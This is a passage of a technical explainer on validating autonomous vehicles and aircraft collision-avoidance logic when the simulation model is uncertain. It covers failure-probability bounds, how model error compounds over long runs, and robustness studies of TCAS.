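# Validating autonomous systems when the model of the system is uncertain

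## What is tested, and where the model can be wrong

System validation means checking that an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, behaves acceptably where people will use it. Such a system makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. Serious failures are so rare that counting them in road tests would take too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites a requirement of hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Changing the software can require new evidence, and road tests expose other road users to the failures that testers are looking for.

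Much testing relies on a model, a description of how the system and its surroundings behave. A simulator is a model that testers can run, thousands of times a night if they have enough computers. People build these models from measurements, physics and some judgement, and no model gets everything right, so a system can pass every test in a simulator and still fail outside it. How far testers can trust a simulated result depends on how wrong the model is and where, which its builders usually know only in part.

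### The system, its surroundings and one run

The system under test is the autonomous system whose safety is in question, including its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions. The road, the weather and the other traffic make up its environment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats the system as a black box, meaning that testers can feed it inputs and watch what it does, but either don't know its internals or find them too complex to reason about. At each time step, the system observes the state of the environment and acts, and the environment moves to a new state. Disturbances are whatever testers vary from outside the system, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movement.

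Each test run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, observations and actions from start to finish. If the system and the environment stay the same, only the disturbances can make runs differ. Corso and colleagues write this as s = f(x), where x is the sequence of disturbances and s is the resulting sequence of states.

The safety requirement, ψ, is a condition on the whole trajectory. For two aircraft, it might be that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Such a requirement forbids a bad event, so a single recorded violation breaks it. It also usually concerns more than the system under test. For example, "the car shall not collide with pedestrians" also depends on the pedestrians, so nobody can check it by examining the car alone. The failure probability is the chance that a run of a stated length violates the requirement. The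 definition includes the length because a 2% risk in ten steps is very different from a 2% risk in a thousand steps.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Once a tester fixes a policy that depends only on the present state, the MDP reduces to a Markov chain, which is a table of probabilities for moving from state to state. In a partially observable MDP, the system can't see the state itself, so the model adds a set of observations and the probability of each one. The policy must then use either the history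 of observations or a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in.

A Markov chain with three states can show most of the difficulties that model error causes. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a vehicle is in normal operation, degraded perception (a dirty camera, low sun) or failure. At each step, a vehicle in normal operation moves to degraded perception with probability a = 0.02, and a vehicle in degraded perception either moves to failure with probability b = 0.1 or returns to normal operation.

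| From | To normal | To degraded | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let n be the probability that the vehicle is in normal operation at some step and d the probability that it is in degraded perception. One step later, these probabilities become 0.98n + 0.9d and 0.02n, and the probability of having failed grows by 0.1d. If the vehicle starts in normal operation, it cannot fail before the second step, when the probability of failure is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. This probability rises to about 1.8% after ten steps and about 9.2% after 50. As a rough check, each step adds slightly under 0.002, so 50 steps add a little less than 10%.

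### Three testing tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals of testing in a simulator. One is falsification, which means searching for any run in which the system violates its requirement, that is, an x such that f(x) ∉ ψ. The run doesn't have to be likely. In the three-state example, any path that ends in failure counts, and the same paths would count if a were 0.2 instead of 0.02.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the violation with the highest probability, the x that maximises p(x) among those with f(x) ∉ ψ. Adaptive stress testing is one well-known method for this. Unlike falsification, it needs a probability p(x) for every sequence of disturbances, which comes from expert judgement or from data. In the example, the most likely failure is the run that degrades on the first step and fails on the second, with probability 0.002. Each extra step of normal driving beforehand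 multiplies this probability by 0.98, and a detour into degraded perception and back multiplies it by 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.

Failure-probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all the violating runs. In symbols, P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where the bracketed term equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise. In the three-state example, this is the 9.2%, and calculating it takes a few lines of arithmetic. The single most likely failure contributes just over a fiftieth of that total, so an engineer who studied only that path would miss nearly all of the risk. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that exact calculation is intractable for realistic systems, so testers have to estimate the probability from runs.

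The tasks depend on the model to different degrees. Falsification needs a simulator that is right about what can happen. The other two tasks also need it to be right about how often it happens, which is harder to establish because there is little data on how often rare disturbances occur.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Corso and colleagues use "validation" for checking that a system fulfils its purpose in its operating environment, and "verification" for proving that it meets its requirements. People who build simulations of physical processes use both words differently. In the US National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), validation determines how well a model represents the real world, and verification determines how well the computer code solves the model's equations. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the "model" is the decision-making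 system itself. The method divides the system's work into observations, beliefs, forecasts, actions and utility, so that a failure of inference is not mistaken for a failure of decision.

System validation checks that the system under test behaves acceptably, while model validation checks that the model represents reality well enough for its intended use. Someone can do either one well and the other badly. For example, a thorough test campaign in a poor simulator combines good system validation with poor model validation, and the test results may not reveal the simulator's faults.

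The words "for its intended use" matter in that definition. The National Academies hold that a claim about a model's accuracy is well founded only for a specified quantity, and that the model's intended use determines how much error is tolerable. In the three-state example, suppose that the true values are a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, but the model uses a = 0.04 and b = 0.05. It gives a 50-step failure probability of 9.0%, against the true 9.2%, so it is very good for estimating that probability. It is useless for estimating how often a backup sensor will have to take over, because it predicts about twice as many spells of degraded perception as really occur. An engineer who uses it to predict the benefit of a camera that makes each spell less dangerous will also start from the wrong danger per spell.

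### Chance and ignorance

Even with a perfect model, nobody could predict whether a particular run will fail, because some variation is due to chance, which is called aleatory uncertainty. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates several times with the same force but does not reach the same speed each time, because of small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. An MDP's transition probabilities describe this variation.

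Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about which model is right. The same authors give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass is fixed, not random, and a better scale would determine it. The distinction matters in practice because data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. In the three-state example, the 9.2% failure probability is aleatory, because about one run in eleven fails if a and b are right. Doubt about whether b is really 0.1 is epistemic.

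A probability can express either kind of uncertainty, which leads to mistakes. The National Academies compare two cases. In the first, a factory makes weapons of which a random 10% do not work. In the second, a weapon that nobody can test is based on speculative science, and there is a 10% chance that the science is wrong and no weapon of that design works. Any one weapon fails with probability 0.1 in both cases, but two weapons fail together with probability 0.01 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the whole stockpile is at risk only in the second. A fleet of cars that share one piece of software is in a similar position. Random failures would be scattered across the fleet at roughly the expected rate, but if the developers were wrong about b, the error would apply to every car at once.

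Most real sources of doubt mix aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems in which software controls physical equipment. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, they classify changing weather as aleatory when it simply varies and as epistemic when the modeller has represented it badly or tested it too little. An MDP with doubtful probabilities has both kinds, because its transitions are random and the modeller is also unsure how likely each one is. An interval MDP, for instance, represents the epistemic part by replacing each transition probability with a range.

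Methods in this field divide over an old dispute about whether to assign probabilities to a quantity when only its range is known. Badings and colleagues hold that someone who knows only the range of the car's mass has no logical justification for calling one value more likely than another. The National Academies take no side in the philosophical debate, but accept spreading probability evenly over an interval for the purpose of calculation. People who agree with Badings and colleagues tend to look for bounds that hold over the whole range, while the others average over it.

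### Where the model can be wrong

The simplest errors are in parameters, where the equation is right but a number in it is wrong. Friction coefficients are a common example, and Khan and colleagues add that masses, drag coefficients and delays are usually estimates as well. Some of these values also drift as the payload changes, parts wear or the battery runs down, so a value that was correct can become wrong.

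A structural error is a mistake in the equations themselves, so changing the parameter values cannot fix it. The National Academies illustrate the difference with a bowling ball dropped from a tower. A simple model includes only gravity, and the experimenter pretends to know only that its strength is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. Timing a few drops narrows that range quickly. The model also leaves out air resistance. This omission hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds, but it would for a basketball, and more accurate timing would not correct it. The three-state example has a similar structural weakness. It makes every spell of degraded perception end after one step, in recovery or in failure, but a vehicle in fog at one step is probably still in fog at the next. No values of a and b can make the chain represent this.

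Other agents are harder to model than friction. A driving simulator has to contain pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who respond to the vehicle, and the modeller has to decide how they respond. One option is to replay recordings of real traffic. The behaviour is then authentic, but the people in the recording were reacting to a different car. If the system under test brakes where the recorded car did not, the cyclist behind keeps riding as recorded.

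Sensing is another source of error. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a simulated camera image can differ from a real one because the virtual scene is wrong or because the model of the camera is wrong. Real sensors also have noise, bias and delay, and a simulator may include the noise but omit the delay. Visual differences between a simulated street and a real one, such as the texture of the road markings, are easy to list, but it is much harder to find out which of them change what the car does.

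A simulation can misrepresent the system under test even when it runs the system's actual software. A neural network trained on real photographs may respond differently to synthetic ones, so the software can behave unrealistically in a simulator. Some simulators avoid this problem by leaving out the perception network and passing object positions, with random errors added, directly to the planning software. The model then includes a guess about the size and pattern of the system's perception errors.

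Lambertenghi and colleagues classify test set-ups by six components, each of which can be simulated or real: the scenario (the road and the conditions), the actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the computing hardware with its control software. Set-ups often mix the two. For example, a real car can drive on an empty track while its computer receives virtual traffic. In their mapping of 235 studies, 76% propose a way to reduce the difference between simulation and reality, but only 61 studies report more than one kind of measurement from among sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Reporting several kinds does not in itself show which discrepancies change whether a system passes a test, and the field has put less work into finding out which similarities a test needs than into making simulators more realistic.

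Another source of doubt lies outside the model. Uncertainty about safety and specification is the most common category in the survey by Khan and colleagues, ahead of uncertainty about the environment and the model. Even a perfect simulator is little help if the requirement testers check with it is incomplete or ambiguous.

### False confidence and false alarms

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding physical run. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it makes test results misleading. When simulated conditions are easier than real ones, failures that occur on the road don't show up in simulation, which produces false confidence. Conditions that are harsher than reality, or just unrealistic, produce false alarms. Nobody can reproduce these failures physically, and engineers end up looking for faults in the simulator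 instead of the car. Both problems occur in practice, and Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which only some simulated failures carried over to a physical platform, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

Testers can catch false alarms more easily than false confidence. A false alarm involves a specific case, and a tester who suspects it can often settle the matter by staging that case on a track, though this takes money and patience. With false confidence, the missed failure could be in any of the thousands of runs that passed, or in a situation the simulator could not produce. To find it, testers have to run physical tests that the simulation gave them no reason to run.

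The same simulator can also underestimate some kinds of failure and overestimate others. Its pedestrians may be too cautious, which produces too few collisions, and its wet roads too slippery, which produces too many skids. If the extra skids roughly offset the missing collisions, the overall simulated failure rate will be close to the real one, and comparing the two rates will not reveal either error.

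### A confidence bound for the simulated failure rate

Testers who run the simulator N times and see k failures want an upper limit on the failure probability that accounts for the finite number of runs. The obvious estimate, k/N, is zero when k is zero, which is not believable for a machine on a public road.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures observed. For any supposed failure rate p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs, and that probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%. In a worked example from NIST, the US standards institute, an inspector finds 4 defective items in 20. The upper limit solves P(4 or fewer defects) = 0.05 and comes to 0.401. The lower limit solves P(4 or more defects) = 0.05 and comes to 0.071. Together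 they form a 90% interval, with 5% left over at each end. The interval is wide because the sample has only 20 items.

If a system fails at rate p, the probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N. For 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.000998, or about 0.001. A system with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would complete 3,000 runs without a failure just under 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for the same data to about 0.0012, so a test report needs to state which bound it uses. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the one-sided bound to about 0.0016.

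*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form of the rule. After n clean samples, meaning samples without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is ln(1/δ)/n at confidence 1 − δ. The number of samples needed rises quickly as the bound tightens, and at 95% confidence, a bound of one failure in a billion takes about three billion clean executions.

The 95% describes the method rather than any one result. It is the frequency with which intervals calculated this way should contain the true value, as Petty explains in *Calculating and Using Confidence Intervals for Model Validation*. That frequency depends on conditions that a test campaign can easily break. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the bound to policies learned by trial and error, requires the runs to be independent and to follow the same distribution. Each run starts from a freshly drawn initial state, with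 fresh noise, in a simulator that carries nothing over from the run before. Three thousand runs of 50 steps contain 150,000 steps, but the steps within a run depend on one another, so the sample size in the formula is 3,000. The simple form of the bound also requires testers to choose the number of runs beforehand. Testers who check the results after every run and stop as soon as they are satisfactory have many chances to stop on a lucky result. They need a bound designed for continuous monitoring, such as the one in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*.

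Even when all these conditions hold, the 0.001 applies only to the simulated failure rate, because the 3,000 runs are sampled from the model. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* explicitly states that this kind of guarantee assumes the tester knows the exact distribution of situations the program will meet. If that distribution is an estimate, the guarantee must also account for the uncertainty in it, which the paper leaves for future work.

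In the three-state example, 3,000 simulated runs would produce about 276 failures and a 95% interval from roughly 8.2% to 10.3%. A million runs would shrink the interval to almost nothing around 9.2%. But suppose that b = 0.1 came from vehicle records of 100 spells of degraded perception, ten of which ended in failure. The same exact statistical method then gives a two-sided 95% interval for b from 0.049 to 0.176. The million simulated runs do not narrow that interval, because they all used b = 0.1.

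## How model errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions

The effect of a wrong value of b on the failure probability depends on how the error accumulates over many steps. If the modeller in the three-state example uses a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, but the true values are twice as large, the model gives a failure probability of 9.2% over 50 steps when the true probability is about 31.7%. Doubling a alone would raise the modelled figure to 17.3%, and doubling b alone would raise it to 17.6%. The two errors nearly multiply because a vehicle has to degrade before it can fail. After two steps, the true risk is exactly four times the modelled one (0.008 against 0.002). After 50 steps, it is only about three and a half times as large, because a vehicle that has already failed can't fail again.

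### A bound that grows with the length of the run

A general bound needs a measure of how wrong the model is at one step. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if a vehicle with degraded perception either recovers or fails, and the probability of recovery is 0.9 in the model but 0.8 in reality, the distance is 0.1.

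Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over the next state is within ε of the true one. The same policy runs in the model and in reality, and a run that enters a failure state never leaves it. We can compare the failure probabilities over H steps using mixed runs, which follow the model for the first k steps and reality for the rest. A mixed run is entirely real when k = 0 and entirely simulated when k = H. Raising k by one switches a single step from reality to the model. The two mixed runs have the same distribution over states before that step, and both follow reality after it. The switch sends at most ε of the probability to different next states. At worst, all of that probability moves from states that are certain to stay safe to states that are certain to fail, so the failure probability changes by at most ε. Getting from the real run to the simulated one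 takes H switches, so their failure probabilities differ by at most Hε.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1. If the simulator gives a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the true probability could be anything from zero to about 10%, so the simulation can't support that figure. Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require an ε of one in a million. By the rule for clean samples, showing that a hazard missing from the model is as rare as one in a million takes about three million observations without it in every state where it might occur.

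Lobel and Parr (2024) tighten the bound slightly in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They track the overlap between the two distributions, which is the probability they share, or one minus the total variation distance. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so the failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. For the numbers above, that is 0.095 instead of 0.1. The improvement matters more in long runs, where Hε exceeds 1 and no longer limits the difference between the two probabilities.

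This second bound is the tightest possible given only ε and H. Lobel and Parr show this with a two-state example. One process always stays in the first state, and the other moves to the second state with probability ε at each step. Suppose the second state is a crash and ε is 0.001. If the first process is the simulator and the other is the real system, the simulator produces no failures, while the real system fails in 9.5% of 100-step runs.

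### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, has a related result called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how a learner should explore. A policy's value is the expected total of the rewards it collects, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct, the lemma bounds the error in the model's estimate of this value by γε/(1 − γ)².

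The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error therefore grows with the square of the horizon, whereas the bound on the failure probability grows only linearly. This is because a run that goes astray at step 10 of 100 can lose reward at all 90 remaining steps but can fail only once. Without discounting, the lemma's bound for H steps is εH(H − 1)/2, or 4.95 out of a possible 100 for the same numbers. A tester who counts near misses per trip needs this quadratic bound, because every step can add a near miss.

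The form of the lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) is the most useful for safety. It first bounds the error by the distance between the distributions over whole trajectories under the model and the real system, then breaks this down into errors at each step. A safety violation is a set of trajectories, so the failure probabilities under the model and the real system can't differ by more than that distance, however the errors arose.

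A better proof won't remove the bound's dependence on the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result and concludes that improvements have to come from training simulators differently. That seems right for bounds that use only ε and H, but a tester who knows more about where the errors lie can get a tighter bound.

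### Why rare failures are more sensitive

An absolute error of 0.001 is negligible for an event with an estimated probability of 0.3, but if the estimate is 0.0001, the true probability could be eleven times as large. Rare failures also tend to need several unlikely steps. The probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities, so relative errors multiply along it. If every step's probability may be off by a factor of 1.05, the probability of a 100-step path may be off by a factor of 1.05^100, or about 130.

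For example, suppose that low sun blinds a camera and that, in the model, the glare lasts from one frame to the next with probability 0.9, when the true value is 0.945. The modeled probability that it lasts through 100 further frames is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, while the true probability is about 1 in 290. The error is this large even though an engineer comparing 0.9 with 0.945 on a plot might well call the model good.

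The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the three-state example with a and b doubled. The shortest path to failure becomes four times as likely. A path with one detour into degraded perception and back becomes about seven times as likely, and one with two detours nearly thirteen times. The relative error in a path's probability grows with the number of unlikely steps in the path.

A step with probability 0.98 can't become 5% more likely, because its probability would exceed 1. The factor of 130 therefore can't apply to a path of mostly uneventful driving, but it can apply to one on which something moderately unlikely keeps happening, such as a persistent sensor bias or a pedestrian who keeps walking without looking up.

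### When the worst case is far too pessimistic

The factor of 130 assumes that all 100 errors are in the same direction. If each step's probability were too high or too low by a factor of 1.05 at random, independently of the others, the errors would mostly cancel, and a typical path's probability would be off by a factor of about 1.6. Whether they cancel depends on their source. A simulator uses the same friction coefficient at every step, so an error in it shifts the probabilities in much the same direction throughout the run. Independent errors are more plausible when each state's probabilities are estimated from separate data and the run visits many different states.

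The bound Hε also uses the largest error anywhere, even if the system almost never goes there. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that instead averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. In the three-state example with both values doubled, the largest error is the 0.1 in degraded perception, so Hε is 5 over 50 steps. Averaging lowers the bound to about 1.03, because the vehicle spends most of its time in normal operation, where the error is 0.02. Neither bound is useful, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The actual difference is 0.225.

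Most of the remaining gap exists because total variation counts all misplaced probability as failure. The model here mainly underestimates how often perception degrades, but even with the true values, perception recovers in four out of five of those episodes. A model can also be badly wrong about which of two harmless lanes a distant car will choose without affecting the risk.

Feedback can also shrink errors. A lane-keeping system that drifts ten centimetres further than the model predicted will steer back, and the discrepancy may be gone two steps later. The bound does not account for this, since it assumes that the real and simulated runs never come back together once they separate. That assumption is much too pessimistic for a well-designed controller in ordinary conditions. It is reasonable near the edge of what the controller can handle, where a small difference determines whether the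 car stops in time.

### When the system's own actions make it worse

Feedback can also lead the system into states where the model is inaccurate. Suppose a simulator overstates the grip of a wet road. The car under test brakes a little late without crashing, and ends up closer to the vehicle in front than any human driver in the modeller's data. The simulator's prediction of how the other driver responds at that distance is therefore a guess, and the car's next action and the state that follows both depend on it.

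The usual check of a learned model can completely miss how errors accumulate. The modeller uses the model to predict the next state from each recorded state, then compares the prediction with what was recorded. Each prediction starts from a real state, so errors cannot build up, and all the states come from the policy that collected the data. The resulting ε describes only those states. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning covers two versions of the lemma. The original needs the largest error over all states and actions, which the survey considers hard to assess in practice. The second accepts an error measured on the recorded data, but adds a term for how far the tested policy differs from the one that collected the data.

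In the three-state example, the modeller has the least data on the state from which the system can fail. At a = 0.02, it takes about 5,000 steps of normal driving to produce the 100 spells of degraded perception that gave the 95% interval for b of 0.049 to 0.176. The same 5,000 steps give a much narrower interval for a, roughly 0.016 to 0.024. If the new software also drives faster through fog than the old software did, the modeller may learn little about it from the 100 spells.

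People who train policies inside learned models often limit compounding error by keeping simulated runs short, and the survey mentions work that uses fewer than ten steps. A tester can't estimate the failure probability of a 100-step run by simulating only its first ten steps.

### Testing on the model used for design

Developers often use a model to choose the policy as well as to test it. An optimiser searches for the policy that scores best in the model, whether that policy scores well because it is good or because the model's errors favour it.

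Suppose ten candidate policies would each fail in 5% of real runs, and a model's estimate for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The candidate that looks best will have an estimated failure probability of about 3.5% on average. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the model really does predict 3.5% for that policy. Having thousands of candidates, or an optimiser that can adjust every action in every state, creates many more opportunities to exploit an error.

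Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the error bound for a single policy. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this allows the chosen policy's failure probability to be up to 0.2 higher than the best policy's, which gives little assurance for a system that should fail only once in 10,000 runs.

The standard remedy is to plan with one model and evaluate the policy on others. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), recommends a fairly simple planning model, to keep the policy from overfitting to details that may be wrong, and an evaluation model as complex as the developers can justify. In its example, an aircraft must avoid another approaching head on. The policy is optimal if the aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to 1 m/s². If the true limit is 0.25 m/s², the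 policy does badly from some starting positions because the aircraft takes longer to reach the climb or descent rate it needs. If the true limit is 1.25 m/s², the policy is slightly safer than planned, so the main concern is overestimating the limit.

The chapter also suggests including some extreme evaluation models, such as one in which aircraft converge at climb rates that may not be physically achievable, to learn what kinds of situations cause failures. If the results hold up under plausible changes to the model, developers can have more confidence in the policy. But they still have to decide which changes are plausible, and evaluation models built from the same data as the planning model may share its errors.

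### Robustness studies of aircraft collision avoidance

Some of the clearest early tests of this kind concern the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large transport aircraft carry. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, using rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over decades. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues proposed having a computer derive the rules from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, but left the effect of errors in that model for further research. Later that year, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki studied that effect in *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*, because they were concerned that inaccuracies in the model could become vulnerabilities in the deployed system.

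*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, a report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), gives the fullest results. They first tested the optimised logic on the same model they had used to produce it. In a million simulated head-on encounters, the logic allowed three near mid-air collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS, and alerted less often. They warned that this simple model was meant to stress the logic and would not accurately estimate performance in real airspace.

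They then changed one parameter, the standard deviation of the random vertical accelerations that represent unpredictable flying. They had optimised the logic for 8 ft/s², and in simulation they varied the true value from 0 to 15 ft/s², with a million encounters at each value tested. Performance got worse above 8 ft/s², but the logic remained safer than TCAS across the whole range. They also calculated the risk from each of 8.7 million starting states to see where a wrong noise level increased the risk most. Calculating this directly from the transition probabilities took eight seconds, whereas they estimated that running simulations from every state would have taken 17 years.

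A harder test changed the structure of the model, using encounters from a much richer one built from nine months of radar recordings. TCAS had a near mid-air collision in 1.13% of these encounters and the optimised logic in 0.0875%, and both alerted in about 93%. A version optimised against three noise levels at once, using robust dynamic programming, reduced the risk to 0.0295% and alerted in 96% of encounters. With a heavier penalty on alerts, this version alerted in 83% of encounters and its risk rose to 0.29%. The report describes the potential gain over TCAS as an order of magnitude, but the figures for this last version give a factor of about four.

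The optimised logic had about 1/56 of the risk of TCAS on the model used to design it, and about 1/13 on the radar-based model. Part of this loss of advantage may not be due to model error, because the second set of encounters was not restricted to head-on approaches. The 0.0875% figure also slightly understates the risk, since it is the lowest rate among the noise settings tried for the design model. Selecting that setting in effect used the evaluation model to make a final design choice.

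Sensor errors had very different effects in the two sets of encounters. In a million encounters from the simpler model, one version of the optimised logic had one near mid-air collision with perfect sensors and 29 with the errors of the existing TCAS sensor, while TCAS itself went from 61 to 75. On the radar-based encounters, the same version of the optimised logic went only from 61 per million to 70, so a test on those encounters alone would have made the sensor model look almost unimportant. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos explain that many of the simpler encounters were head-on, where an error in the other aircraft's bearing can make the logic misjudge that aircraft's heading and fail to alert.

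The absolute rates in the report are less reliable than the comparisons. TCAS has a rate of 1.13% in one test and 0.0143% in another, although both tests use encounters from the radar-based model.

Wrong models of the pilot had the largest effects. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) optimised collision avoidance logic for three models of how a pilot responds to an alert. In the deterministic model, the pilot always responds after a fixed delay. In the other two, the delay is random. When the advice changes, a pilot in the "linear" model may ignore all advice, while a pilot in the "quadratic" model may continue the old manoeuvre. The study tested each version of the logic, and TCAS, with all three kinds of pilot in half a million encounters.

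| Logic | Deterministic pilot | Linear pilot | Quadratic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for deterministic pilot | 58 | 140 | 93 |
| Designed for linear pilot | 59 | 72 | 65 |
| Designed for quadratic pilot | 73 | 79 | 67 |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 |

*Near mid-air collisions per million encounters.*

The logic designed for a deterministic pilot had 142% more near mid-air collisions with the linear pilot, and 61% more with the quadratic pilot, than with the deterministic one. These figures, which Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer emphasise, don't isolate the effect of a wrong model. TCAS was not optimised for any of these pilots, and its near mid-air collisions still rose by 138% and 82%, so much of the increase must come from the pilots being harder to help. Comparing two versions of the logic with the same pilot is fairer. With the linear pilot, designing for the wrong model roughly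 doubled the risk, from 72 to 140 per million.

Designing for the less predictable pilot worsened performance very little when the pilot was deterministic. The linear version had 59 near mid-air collisions per million compared with 58, a difference well within the statistical error of about 10%. It alerted in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

All three models have the same average delay of five seconds before the pilot responds to a first alert. If the modellers had compared only that average with flight records, they could have judged the deterministic model accurate even though it omits variation in the delay. Later validation work does not seem to have fully addressed this problem. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve observes that studies of airborne collision avoidance have relied on simulating large sets of encounters and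 have considered sensor errors and variation between pilots only to a limited extent.

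## Worst-case safety bounds over a set of possible models

The studies of aircraft collision avoidance tried a few alternative models, and the real airspace may resemble none of them. Worst-case methods calculate the highest failure probability that any model in the set consistent with the data can produce. If the true model is in that set, the true failure probability can't exceed this bound.

The bound Hε is crude because it allows for the largest one-step error at every step. A modeller who tracks which transitions are uncertain, and by how much, can get a much tighter bound. The usual tool is the interval MDP, which replaces each transition probability with a range.

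### From counts to intervals

Modellers get the ranges by counting recorded transitions. If k of n recorded visits to a state led to a particular next state, k/n estimates the transition probability, and a confidence interval around it gives the range. This can be the exact interval for a proportion or a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality, which places the true probability within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of k/n with confidence 1 − δ. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) outlines the general procedure, which is to bound every transition probability and then solve the resulting interval MDP.

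The final bound relies on all the intervals being right at once. If a model has 10,000 intervals and each has a 5% chance of missing its true value, about 500 of them will miss. The standard correction shares out the permitted error. With m intervals and a permitted error of 5% overall, each interval gets confidence 1 − 0.05/m. The chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, even if the intervals depend on one another. Researchers sometimes leave this correction out. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, point to an earlier method that spends the full error allowance again at each stage of its inference, so the chance of a mistake somewhere could exceed the stated one. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for a guarantee that holds with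 a stated confidence and up to a stated error.)

The vehicle records in the three-state example cover 5,000 steps of normal driving and 100 spells of degraded perception. For the intervals for a and b to both hold with 95% confidence, each needs 97.5% confidence. The exact method then gives 0.016 to 0.025 for a and 0.044 to 0.188 for b, only slightly wider than the separate 95% intervals. The correction stays modest in large models because m affects the width only through a logarithm. By Hoeffding's formula, sharing the 5% among 10,000 intervals instead of two makes each about 1.7 times as wide, if the number of visits per state stays the same. The main difficulty is getting enough visits to thousands of states.

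Like the simple bound for simulated runs, these formulas are valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. Algorithms that use earlier results to decide where to sample next, such as those in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), need intervals that hold simultaneously for all sample sizes.

Transitions that never appear in the data are harder to deal with. The three-state chain has no direct jump from normal operation to failure. If no such jump occurred in 5,000 steps, the rule for clean samples still allows a probability of up to 0.0006 per step, or about 3% over 50 steps. Leaving the transition out of the model could therefore understate the risk of failure by up to about three percentage points.

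Over runs of unlimited length, even a very unlikely transition that never appeared in the data eventually matters. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* notes that guarantees on the probability of ever reaching a state are therefore impossible in general, unless the modeller knows which transitions exist or how small a non-zero probability can be. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 visits to a state without seeing a given transition are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents a method that needs only such a minimum. It often gave reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee would have taken longer than the age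 of the universe, even for a handful of states. The minimum still has to be justified by something other than the data.

### The robust Bellman recursion

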